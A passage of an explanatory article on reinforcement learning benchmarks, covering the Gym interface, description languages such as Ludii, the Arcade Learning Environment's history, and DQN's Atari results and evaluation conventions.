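# The Arcade Learning Environment and the DeepMind Control Suite as standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, and why benchmarks written in description languages were adopted less

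## Reinforcement learning benchmarks and how their environments are written

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually demonstrate new RL algorithms on games or simulated robots, and most use the same few collections of tasks. Two of the best known are the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which turns Atari 2600 console games into learning problems, and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of tasks in which the learner moves a simulated body.

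In another family of benchmarks, each game or problem is written by its author in a small special-purpose language, so changing a rule or adding a level means editing a few lines of text. Far fewer RL researchers have used these benchmarks, despite this apparent advantage. Understanding how the two families differ requires knowing what an RL problem consists of and what kind of software implements it.

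### Agents, environments and Markov decision processes

The program that learns is the *agent*, and the simulated problem in which it acts is the *environment*. At every time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In most benchmarks, this exchange is divided into *episodes*, such as one game of tic-tac-toe from the empty board to a win or a draw.

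The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024), in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four components:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in;
- *A*, the action space, which is the set of all actions the agent may ever choose from;
- *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
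- *ρ*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that the agent receives reward *r* after that transition.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

Suppose the agent plays tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moves at random. A state is an arrangement of marks on the nine cells, and an action is a choice of cell. If the agent opens in the centre, eight cells remain and the opponent may take any of them, so there are eight possible next states, each with probability 1/8. The reward is 0 until the game ends, and then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The opponent has disappeared into the transition probabilities, which is how a game for two fits a model with a single agent. (When several agents learn at once, researchers use an extension, the Markov game.)

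A *policy*, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability with which the agent picks each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms work with a discounted version of that sum:

*G*₀ = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …, with 0 < γ ≤ 1

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a win on the agent's third move is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start of the game and a win on the fourth move is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the agent gets a higher return by winning sooner. With γ = 1, both wins are worth 1.

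Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A single frame of a video game, for example, shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. Theorists model this as a *partially observable* MDP, which adds a set of observations and a rule that links states to them. Different states may produce the same observation.

### What makes a set of environments a benchmark

*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) defines a benchmark as a software library or dataset together with guidelines for its standard use and performance measures, fixed in advance, for ranking algorithms. An environment alone therefore does not qualify. The paper contrasts benchmarks with test environments, such as the simulator of a particular robot for which an engineer needs a controller. The engineer wants the trained policy itself, whereas a researcher who trains an agent on Atari games uses the agent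 only to judge the method that produced it. The games stand in for a wider class of problems, which nobody has specified very precisely.

Standardizing how a benchmark is used is harder in reinforcement learning than in image recognition, where a benchmark is mostly a set of labelled pictures. A reinforcement learning environment is a running program, with its own bugs and operating system requirements. When OpenAI released its Gym toolkit in 2016, it complained that existing collections lacked variety and were often difficult to set up, and that published papers used slightly different versions of the same task. A small change in the reward function or the set of actions can make a task much easier or harder, so results from papers that differ in this way do not measure the same thing.

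In *OpenAI Gym*, the paper that accompanied the release, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring both the average total reward per episode once learning is complete and the amount of experience the agent needs to get there. They wanted researchers to report the second as well because anyone with enough computing power can raise the first. They also acknowledged that researchers can tune an algorithm to the problems used to evaluate it, since an RL agent normally trains and is tested in the same environment. In image recognition, organisers can prevent this by holding back a hidden test set. To address the problem in RL, they asked users to publish their code and a write-up, which relies more on social convention than on testing.

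### The Gym interface

Gym's lasting contribution was its programming interface. An environment that follows it has to supply four things:

- an observation space, which declares what form observations take (for tic-tac-toe, nine cells with three possible values each);
- an action space, which declares every action the agent may ever choose (the integers 0 to 8);
- a `reset` function, which puts the environment in a starting state and returns the first observation;
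- a `step` function, which takes an action, moves the environment on by one time step, and returns the new observation and the reward, along with a signal for the end of the episode.

The correspondence with the MDP is close but mostly implicit. The programmer writes a procedure that produces the next state, without listing the transition probabilities, and *P* is the distribution that procedure follows.

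Brockman and colleagues chose not to define an interface for agents, so that researchers could organise their algorithms' code as they liked. They also gave every environment a version number and promised to raise it whenever the behaviour changed, so an altered `CartPole-v0` would become `CartPole-v1`. The first release covered both Atari games, through ALE, and simulated robots running on the MuJoCo physics engine. The Control Suite also runs on MuJoCo but has its own interface, though the difference matters little in practice. *PyFlyt* (2023), a paper on a drone simulator, mentions a wrapper called Shimmy that converts Control Suite environments to the Gym form.

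OpenAI did little work on Gym after releasing it. By late 2020 nobody was maintaining it, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), a nonprofit that looks after open-source RL software. OpenAI gave control of the code to the group behind the foundation in early 2021, and in October 2022 the group released Gymnasium, a maintained copy that users could adopt by changing one line of their programs. By then, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times, and more than 32,000 GitHub projects used it.

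Gym had a single flag for the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) separates *termination*, where the state itself ends the episode, from *truncation*, where time runs out, and this distinction can affect scores. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it. That value is zero after termination, but after truncation the agent could have gone on collecting reward, so the algorithm should use an estimate instead of zero. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the last lap terminates the episode, the agent may as well cross the line in a state that would lead to a crash a moment later, but if the last lap only truncates it, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

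The standard interface gives an agent no way to look ahead. The agent can advance the simulation only by calling `step`, which commits it to the move. Planning algorithms, such as the tree search in chess and Go programs, need a *forward model*, a simulator that the agent can query to see what an action would lead to before taking it. The simplest forward model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state without changing the real game. Gymnasium has a secondary interface with a separate transition function of this kind, but most RL code uses `step`. Scores earned with a forward model are therefore hard to compare with scores earned by trial and error alone.

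### Three ways to build an environment

The Gym interface specifies how an agent interacts with an environment, but not where the environment comes from. One option is to run an existing program inside an emulator, software that imitates the original machine. ALE does this with commercial Atari games, using the researchers' own code to read the screen and score and pass on the agent's joystick movements. This gives researchers finished games, designed for people, without having to write any. However, the rules are in the original machine code, and there is no convenient way to change them apart from whatever switches the original programmers provided.

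More commonly, someone programs the simulator from scratch in a general-purpose language such as Python or C++. For tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the program might look like this in pseudocode:

```
observation space: 9 cells, each EMPTY, CIRCLE or CROSS
action space:      integers 0 to 8

function reset():
    board = 9 EMPTY cells
    return board

function step(action):
    if board[action] is not EMPTY:
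        return board, reward -1, finished
    board[action] = CIRCLE
    if three CIRCLEs in a line:
        return board, reward 1, finished
    if no cell is EMPTY:
        return board, reward 0, finished
    reply = random choice among EMPTY cells
    board[reply] = CROSS
    if three CROSSes in a line:
        return board, reward -1, finished
    return board, reward 0, not finished
```

Even here the programmer had to make choices that the rules of the game do not settle. In this code, an agent that picks an occupied cell loses at once, but another programmer might ignore the move or let the agent try again. The opponent plays at random, but it could be written to play well. OpenAI warned about small differences like these, and a reader of the published results is unlikely to notice them because they are in the middle of the code.

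The remaining option is to write a description. A *description language* is a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language for one kind of subject matter, in which an author sets down a whole environment, including its rules and goals. A compiler or interpreter then turns the text into a working simulator. Ludii, a system from Maastricht University for modelling the world's traditional strategy games, has such a language. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal*, give a complete description of tic-tac-toe, which runs as follows with explanatory comments added:

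```
(game "Tic-Tac-Toe"
    (players 2)                  // they alternate by default
    (equipment {
        (board (square 3))       // three cells by three
        (piece "Disc" P1)        // the first player's mark
        (piece "Cross" P2)       // the second player's mark
    })
    (rules
        (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))       // fill any free cell
        (end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))  // three in a row wins
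    )
)
```

This text leaves out much of the game because the compiler supplies it. Players take turns unless the author states otherwise, and a full board without a winner counts as a draw. The compiler also contains the code that finds lines on a board, which other games can use. Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ludii* that an author can change the size or shape of a board through a single parameter. A Python programmer could make the board size a parameter too, but would have to do so again for each game. Ludii also provides a forward model for every game described in it, since its core is a function from a state and a list of actions to the next state.

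However, the description doesn't include an opponent or declare an action space. To train an RL agent on it, someone still has to decide who plays the crosses and work out that there are nine possible moves. The Gym interface requires the number of moves to be stated in advance, even though a human reader can see it at a glance.

This convenience depends on a compiler, which takes serious engineering to build. For that reason, as Soemers and colleagues remark in their 2024 agenda, a description language makes sense only for a whole set of environments. A single problem is easier to program directly.

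### Where the line blurs

The Control Suite is an awkward case, because part of it does consist of descriptions. MuJoCo loads its bodies from text files in an XML format called MJCF. A pole on a hinge takes a few lines:

```
<body name="pole" pos="0 0 1">
    <joint name="hinge" type="hinge" axis="0 1 0"/>
    <geom type="capsule" fromto="0 0 0 0 0 1" size="0.05"/>
</body>
```

MJCF has its own compiler, and MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the guide to the format, describes MJCF as partly a file format for models and partly a programming language. An MJCF file and the physics engine together largely determine the MDP's states, actions and transitions, but the file doesn't specify a goal. The reward function determines whether the agent should balance the pole, swing it or keep it still. In the Control Suite, this function is written in ordinary Python, as is the code that sets the starting position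 and assembles the observations. A user can lengthen the pole by editing the XML but has to write code to create a different task. The Control Suite therefore belongs with the programmed simulators, even though it describes its bodies in a special-purpose language.

Ludii also makes the distinction between description languages and programming languages less clear, because its language is a simplified view of a Java library and the system generates the grammar automatically from the library's source code. Piette and colleagues quote an earlier remark that any programming language is in a sense a game description language. That is true of expressive power, so expressive power cannot distinguish the two families. The practical difference is whether the rules and goals of each environment are in a short text, separate from the code that runs them, where a person or another program can read and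 change them.

Soemers and colleagues list eleven examples of description languages, for planning problems, board games and video games. Their research agenda argues that RL researchers should pay more attention to benchmarks written in such languages, but observes that the languages' "adoption as benchmarks within the RL community is restricted" compared with that of ALE and the Control Suite. This is puzzling, because a description is much easier to change than an Atari cartridge.

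## The Arcade Learning Environment: Atari games as a test of general agents

The Arcade Learning Environment began as the software for a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, supervised by Michael Bowling. In *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games*, Naddaf (2010) set out to build programs that could play almost any game for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977.

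Researchers had already written programs that played parts of *Unreal Tournament*, *Infinite Mario* and other video games. But they designed each one for a single game and usually gave it important facts directly, such as the positions of the player's character and the enemies. Naddaf allowed only assumptions that hold across many games. A program could rely on important objects having distinct colours, for example, but not on the player's character being yellow.

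Naddaf called the software the Atari 2600 Learning Environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013), by Bellemare, Naddaf, Joel Veness and Bowling, presented a faster version under its present name, along with an evaluation method and a large set of baseline results. The four had released a preprint in July 2012.

Bowling has since played down the project's ambition. In a podcast interview quoted in the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *The Untold Story of the Atari Benchmark* (2024), he said he had not been trying to change the field: "I just wanted to do RL research with this." He liked that experiments were quick, because a researcher can try many more ideas when results take a day or a week instead of a year. The group's public statements at the time were bolder. On its project page, the University of Alberta's *General Atari 2600 Game Playing* (2010), the group complained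 that AI had no widely agreed measure of general ability and offered Atari games as a platform for one.

### From cartridge to learning problem

The emulator inside ALE is an open-source program called Stella. The interface that ALE adds to it predates Gym's by several years but supplies much the same things:

- **Observation.** The agent receives the screen, a grid 160 pixels wide and 210 high in which each pixel has one of 128 colours. It can receive the console's memory instead, which is only 128 bytes.
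- **Actions.** The joystick has nine positions (eight directions and the centre), and its one button is either up or down, which gives 9 × 2 = 18 actions.
- **Reward.** In most games, the reward is the change in the score since the previous frame.
- **Episodes.** An episode starts when ALE resets the game and stops when the game is over.

The reward takes more work to obtain than this list suggests, because the emulator has no function that returns the score. The score is stored in the 128 bytes of memory, at an address that differs from game to game, and Naddaf had to find it by hand for each one. In *Boxing*, where the agent fights a computer opponent, the reward also has to account for the opponent's points. Naddaf usually detected the end of a game by watching the number of remaining lives, which in some games can take up to 200 frames (more than three seconds) to drop after the character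 dies. Researchers therefore had to write a small part of each learning problem themselves, even though they didn't have to rewrite the games' rules.

A high score also doesn't always mean good play. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

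A real Atari console produces 60 frames per second. Naddaf's first version of the environment ran at up to 2,000, and the 2013 version ran at up to 6,000, a hundred times the speed of the console.

ALE can also save and restore the complete state of the emulator, which lets a program use any game as a forward model. The program can save the current state, try an action, see what reward follows, then restore the state and try another action without knowing the game's rules.

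The software is still in use. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list a version from May 2026 that can run in a web browser.

### Varied, interesting and made by someone else

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, meaning one method's ability to do well at many tasks without being adapted to each. They argued that the test domains should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, individually interesting enough to represent problems an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party so that they are free of experimenter's bias.

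The last requirement best explains why they chose commercial games. A researcher who designs both an algorithm and its test can easily favour the algorithm without meaning to. If the algorithm works best when the world divides into rooms, for instance, the researcher may build a world of rooms. Competitions in general game playing, planning and reinforcement learning had already tried to encourage general methods, but Bellemare and colleagues objected that researchers wrote the domains for these competitions. Atari's programmers wrote their games to sell, and could not have favoured a learning algorithm that researchers would test thirty years later.

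The Alberta project page links independence to the second requirement. A method can be so general that it is useless, and artificial problems might not expose this. According to the page, Atari games carry little risk of rewarding such methods because people designed each game to interest other people.

This argument is convincing about who wrote the games, but researchers still decided which ones to include. Naddaf reduced the scope for bias by drawing 50 test games at random from 123 candidates. These were the games on a Wikipedia list of 595 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. The requirement of a Wikipedia page presumably tilts the sample towards well-known games. Variety is also limited because every game has to fit the same joystick, small screen and tiny memory. Naddaf considered this simplicity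 an advantage, because it made the console a more practical starting point than modern machines with 3D graphics and surround sound.

### Why the agents get no description of the rules

In domain-independent planning and the General Game Playing competition, programs receive a formal description of the possible states and how actions change them, written in a logic-based language. ALE provides no such description. A learning agent observes only the screen or the memory, and a search agent can run the emulator but cannot inspect its workings.

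Naddaf gives two reasons why this difference matters. One is that a program can analyse a formal description of the rules and derive heuristics from it, such as an estimate of how far a position is from the goal. An agent that has only pixels must discover for itself that some of them form an enemy.

The other is the effort of writing descriptions, which an emulator avoids. Writing them becomes impractical as games get more complex. Naddaf accepts that someone could in theory define *Space Invaders* or *River Raid* in the languages of planning or General Game Playing, but calls doing so in practice "prohibitively expensive".

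The first document about ALE thus argues explicitly against description languages as a source of benchmarks. This argument is a judgement, since Naddaf did not try to write such a description or estimate how long one would take. It also concerns general-purpose logical languages, in which an author has to define even movement and collision from scratch. A language designed for arcade games could have these built in.

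### The first learning agents

For their baseline experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used SARSA(λ), which was already a standard RL algorithm. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted return an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. There are far too many Atari screens to store a value for each, so the algorithm describes a state by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether there is any red in the top left corner. Each feature has a weight *θ* for each action, and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the features that are present:

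*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *θ*(*i*, *a*), summed over the features *i* present in *s*

After each step, the agent has received a reward *r*, reached a new state *s′* and chosen its next action *a′*. It then computes how wrong its earlier estimate was:

δ = *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the agent estimated a value of 10, received no reward, and now estimates 20 for its next move. With γ = 0.9, the error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, so the first estimate was too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm adds 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 to the weight of every feature that was present.

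The parameter λ sets how much of the correction also applies to earlier moves. The weight of a feature last present one step before changes by a fraction γλ of the full correction, one from two steps before by (γλ)², and so on. If λ = 0.5, the first fraction is 0.45 and that feature's weight rises by 0.36. A point scored now therefore raises the estimated value of the moves that led up to it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes acts at random to keep exploring.

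Because the estimate is a plain sum, it can only be as good as the features. The experiments compared five ways of producing them:

- **Basic** removes the background, divides the screen into a coarse grid and records which colours appear in each block.
- **BASS** does the same with only eight colours, but adds every pair of features, so that it can represent "yellow here and red there".
- **DISCO** looks for objects. It groups pixels into shapes, sorts the shapes into classes, and records where the objects are and how fast they are moving.
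- **LSH** uses random projections to reduce the whole screen to a short code, chosen so that similar screens tend to get similar codes.
- **RAM** ignores the screen and uses the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, along with every pair of bits, which comes to about 525,000 features.

The agents chose an action every five frames, and an episode lasted at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes of normal play. In each trial, an agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on its average over 500 more, played without learning. Bellemare and colleagues ran 30 trials for each feature set on each of 55 games, 8,250 trials in all. Training in a single trial could take 90 million frames, or over four hours at the emulator's top speed, and the full experiment would have been impractical on a console running in real time.

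Learning agents beat the simple baselines in 40 of the 55 games. The baselines acted at random, repeated a single action, or repeated a single action with occasional random moves. They can be hard to beat. Naddaf had noticed that in *River Raid*, an agent that only presses the fire button always reaches the second stage, which human players often fail to do on their first few attempts. In *Journey Escape*, where scores are usually negative, Naddaf's BASS agent averaged about −11,900, while repeating the best single action scored about −5,400.

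No feature set was always best. In Naddaf's thesis, the RAM agent was the strongest learner, and Naddaf suggested this was because memory, unlike a single screen, contains all the relevant information about the past. In the 2013 experiments, BASS generally did best, and access to memory gave no overall advantage. The two studies used different episode lengths and amounts of training, among other things, so the ranking of methods was not stable even with the same games and learning algorithm.

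### Search with the emulator as a forward model

The other baseline agents did not learn. They used the save and restore functions to look ahead from the current state, chose the most promising action, and then repeated the process. Bellemare and colleagues tested two search methods.

Breadth-first search tries every action, then every action after each of those, and so on until it runs out of time. With 18 actions, there are 18⁴ = 104,976 sequences of only four decisions, so the agent cannot see far ahead. UCT, a method that had worked well in the game of Go, explores selectively. At each point in the tree, it follows the branch *c* with the highest value of

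*V*(*c*) + *C*√(ln *n*(*s*) / *n*(*c*))

Here *V*(*c*) is the average result of the branch so far, *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to the current state, *n*(*c*) is the number of visits to the branch, and *C* is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, so UCT mostly follows good branches but still tries the others. At the edge of the tree, it plays random moves to estimate the result. In *Seaquest*, Naddaf's UCT agent could look up to 600 frames (ten seconds) ahead, compared with 80 frames for the full search.

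Search did much better than learning. In the 2013 paper, the two search methods together outperformed both the learners and the simple baselines in 49 of the 55 games. Naddaf found the same pattern earlier, with three of the feature sets and different settings. The table shows how often each agent did significantly better than two of the simple baselines on Naddaf's 50 test games.

| Agent | Beat random play | Beat the best single action |
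|---|---|---|
| BASS (learning) | 72% | 56% |
| DISCO (learning) | 56% | 48% |
| RAM (learning) | 90% | 74% |
| Full-tree search | 88% | 86% |
| UCT search | 94% | 88% |

Only the search agents had a forward model, so these results do not show that search is the better technique. Search was also very slow. Naddaf's agents ran at about two frames per second, so 100 episodes of one game took more than a day.

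In most of the games where search did not score highest, rewards take many steps to reach. In *Freeway*, for example, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the far side. Random moves from the bottom of the screen almost never get it across, so every branch of the search tree appears to be worth zero and the agent wanders aimlessly. A learning agent has the same difficulty at first. Once it has scored a few times, though, it can pass the value of the reward back to earlier positions, while this kind of search agent keeps nothing from one game to the next.

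### Tuning games and test games

Someone must choose the settings of an algorithm such as SARSA(λ), including the learning rate, λ and the amount of random exploration. The feature sets also have settings, such as the size of the grid. Researchers commonly tried many values on a problem and reported how well the best ones did on that same problem. Naddaf objected that readers could not tell how much work it had taken to find good values, or how easily new ones could be found for a different problem.

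There were enough Atari games to tune agents on some and test them on others. Naddaf developed and tuned every agent on four games, then fixed the settings and ran the agents on the 50 randomly chosen games. Bellemare and colleagues did the same with five tuning games: *Asterix*, *Beam Rider* (one of Naddaf's test games), *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They used the remaining 50 games only for the final evaluation.

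The procedure resembles the hidden test set of image recognition, except that an image classifier has to label the test pictures without further training, while an ALE agent starts afresh on each test game and trains on it for 5,000 episodes. The researchers' algorithm, feature design and settings carry over to the test games, but nothing an agent learned in *Seaquest* carries over to *Boxing*. The split therefore guards against researchers fitting a method to the games they used to develop it, but it does not measure whether a trained agent could cope with a game, or even a level, that it had never played.

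In the first set of results, DISCO did reasonably well on the five tuning games, but its performance fell sharply on the other 50. If Bellemare and colleagues had reported only the tuning games, DISCO would have looked like a sound general method. Its method of finding objects relies on assumptions that many games break, such as that the background stays still and that objects fall into a few recognisable classes.

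Later researchers often dropped the split between tuning games and test games. In 2017, Machado and colleagues found that some had chosen their settings using the entire suite, and that others had optimised them separately for each game. They recommended restoring the split, because the standard suite had only about 60 games and the field as a whole could overfit to them.

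## DQN and how Atari scores became a common measure

Much of that later research grew out of one algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), developed at DeepMind, a London AI company. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced DQN and tested it on seven ALE games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) reported results for an improved version on 49 games. Other researchers adopted the algorithm along with most of its creators' choices about how to run and score Atari experiments.

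### How DQN works

Like the SARSA(λ) agents in the first ALE experiments, DQN estimates the action values *Q*(*s*, *a*). Its neural network learns features from the screen instead of relying on hand-designed ones. The description below follows the 2015 version.

The agent first simplifies the picture. The console could display few moving objects at once, so Atari games often draw an object only in every other frame. To keep such objects visible, the agent takes the higher of each pixel's values in the current frame and the one before. It then discards colour, shrinks the image to 84 × 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent images. The network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, which show where the ball is and which way it is moving.

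The network is convolutional, meaning that its early layers slide small filters across the image and respond to local patterns wherever they appear. Three such layers feed a layer of 512 units, and the final layer outputs an estimated value for each action available in the game (between 4 and 18). DQN therefore gets all the values in a single pass, whereas a network that took the action as an input alongside the image would have to run once per action.

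The agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1. The emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames before the agent chooses again. This *frame skip* saves time because running the emulator takes much less computation than running the network. But in 2013, before they began combining adjacent frames, Mnih and colleagues noticed that a skip of four made the lasers in *Space Invaders* invisible, because the lasers blinked in time with the skip. They used a skip of three for that game.

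After each action, the agent stores a record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) in a *replay memory*, which holds the latest million records. To learn, it draws 32 of them at random. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that learned from them in order would train on almost the same situation many times in a row. Also, if the agent currently tends to go left, most of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, which may strengthen that tendency. Drawing at random reduces both problems by mixing experience from many earlier stages of training, and the agent can learn from each record more than once.

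For each record, the agent computes a target:

*y* = *r* + γ max *Q̂*(*s′*, *a′*), taking the maximum over the actions *a′*

If the episode ended at that step, the target is simply *r*. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the current estimate:

*L* = (*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))²

Suppose the network's estimate of an action's value is 5, the action earned a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 6. With γ = 0.99, as in the paper, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94 and the loss is (6.94 − 5)² ≈ 3.76. Training changes the network's weights slightly to reduce this loss. SARSA would have used the value of the action the agent took next. Because DQN uses the value of the best available action instead, it can learn from old records of play, made when an earlier version of the network chose actions differently.

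*Q̂* is the *target network*, a copy of the first network that the agent refreshes only every 10,000 steps. Raising the estimate for one state tends to raise it for similar states, including the next one. If a single network produced both the estimates and their targets, raising an estimate would tend to raise its target too, and the estimates could oscillate or grow without limit. The 2013 version had no separate target network.

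During training, DQN also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The same learning rate can then work for both *Pong*, where each point counts 1, and games with scores in the tens of thousands, but the agent cannot distinguish small rewards from large ones.

Mnih and colleagues tested components of DQN by disabling them, and performance fell each time. The agent did far worse without the replay memory, according to Google Research's 2015 account of the work, *From Pixels to Actions*.

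### From seven games to 49

In 2013, each agent trained for 10 million frames. The table compares the agents' average scores with those of random play, SARSA with its best set of hand-designed features, and an expert human who had played each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random | SARSA | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 996 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 5.2 | 168 | 31 |
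| *Enduro* | 0 | 129 | 470 | 368 |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | −19 | 20 | −3 |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 614 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| *Seaquest* | 110 | 665 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat SARSA on every game and the human player on three. An earlier program, which evolved its networks and used a hand-made object detector, still had a better result on *Space Invaders*, so DQN held the record among programs on six games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, mistakenly reports that DQN reached human level on six games.

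Mnih and colleagues kept the network's design and nearly all its settings the same for every game, but they trained a new network from scratch on each one, so a network trained on *Pong* cannot play *Breakout*. Like the first ALE experiments, their work demonstrated the generality of the learning method rather than of any trained network.

The 2015 experiment used a larger network and trained it for much longer, on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play at the console's normal speed. (The paper's figure is 50 million because it counts only the frames on which the agent made a decision.) DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks. It averaged zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must get through a long series of obstacles before scoring.

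### The human-normalised score

An average of raw scores over 49 games would mean little, because a point in *Pong* is worth far more than a point in *Atlantis*. Mnih and colleagues therefore put every game on a common scale:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes with the sound off. In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.7, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2:

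100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 100 × 399.5 / 30.1 ≈ 1,327%

In *Seaquest*, the same calculation gives 26%. DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games, and the paper's claim that it performed comparably to a human is based on that threshold.

The scale divides DQN's lead over random play by the tester's lead, which was small in *Video Pinball*. The tester averaged 17,298 there and random play 16,257, so DQN's score of 42,684 becomes 2,539%. This one game adds about 52 percentage points to DQN's mean of 241% over all 49 games. Researchers came to prefer the median, which is 93.5%. But the median of 49 scores is the 25th in order, which for DQN is its score on *Fishing Derby*. It would stay the same if DQN learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* half as well as the tester.

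The human reference score also depends on who plays and for how long. For *Space Invaders*, it was 3,690 in the 2013 paper and 1,652 in the 2015 paper, perhaps partly because the 2015 paper limited each episode to five minutes.

### A table that others could copy

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, made the first of many improvements to DQN that researchers measured against the *Nature* results. They had noticed a flaw in the target. Suppose all the actions in a state are truly worth 0, and the network's estimates are off by random amounts spread evenly between −1 and 1. The highest of *m* such estimates will on average be (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1), so with all 18 joystick actions it is 17/19, or about 0.89. DQN picks out the highest estimate every time it computes a target, and therefore tends to be too optimistic.

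Double DQN reduces DQN's overestimation of action values by using the current network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. The main comparison kept DQN's other settings so that any difference would come from this change. The median human-normalized score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%.

Researchers did not have to rerun DQN to compare their algorithms with it, because the *Nature* paper included a table of its scores for each game. They later tested eight more games, which brought the list to the 57 that subsequent papers treated as standard. Training on one game took about a week on a single graphics processor (GPU), so running one algorithm once on all 57 would take more than a year of GPU time. This gave researchers a strong incentive to copy their rivals' scores from published tables. The copied scores were comparable only if researchers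 kept the rest of the experiment the same, including the small grey images, the stack of four frames, the frame skip, the clipped rewards and the 200 million frames of training. DQN's settings became a convention in this way, even though Mnih and colleagues had picked many of them for convenience.

Small departures from the convention could change scores a lot. Van Hasselt and colleagues also reported a second test, in which each episode begins from a position in a human expert's game and can last up to 30 minutes. In an evaluation by another DeepMind group, DQN's median under these conditions was 47.5%, about half its usual figure.

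### How evaluation methods diverged

By 2017, hundreds of papers had used ALE. Machado and colleagues examined how the papers' methods differed and concluded that many comparisons between them were misleading. They attributed this partly to the resources needed to rerun other people's algorithms.

One difference is when an episode ends. The first ALE experiments ended it when the game was over, whereas DQN's training episodes ended whenever the player lost a life. This may teach an agent to avoid dying, but it uses information specific to some games, and other researchers had found that it can make performance worse. The inconsistency remains, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) found that, by default, two popular software libraries end episodes when a life is lost and two others do not. In Castro's experiments, this setting alone could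 change DQN's results substantially.

Papers also measured training differently. Bellemare and colleagues had given every agent 5,000 episodes, but good players survive longer, so an agent that learned quickly also received more experience. Counting frames, as in the DQN papers, avoids this. But the DQN researchers tested the agent at regular intervals and reported the score of its best version. If scores fluctuate, the best of 50 tests will usually overstate how well the algorithm performs, and a reader cannot see whether the agent later got worse. Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.

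They also noted that the original DQN results came from a single training run per game. When they ran DQN five times on each of 60 games, it did about as well overall as SARSA with a newer set of hand-designed features called Blob-PROST, and each method was better on an equal number of games. After only 10 million frames, DQN was ahead on fewer than a fifth of the games. DQN therefore beat linear methods in the *Nature* paper partly because the hand-designed features available at the time were weaker. DQN's ability to learn its features without human help remains important.

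The original split between tuning games and test games survived only in part. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings through an informal search on five games and kept them fixed for the rest, but they included those five among the 49 games in their results. Tuning had a large effect in experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues. When games began from human starting positions, Double DQN's median score was 88.4% with DQN's settings and 116.7% with adjusted ones. They still thought the games were too varied for anyone to overfit to them through tuning alone. According to Castro, separate tuning games had become less common by 2025, and researchers often reported results on the same games they had used for tuning.

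### Memorising a deterministic game

Neither the Atari 2600 nor the original ALE had a source of randomness. Almost every game started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always had the same result. An agent could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence and repeating it, without using the screen image.

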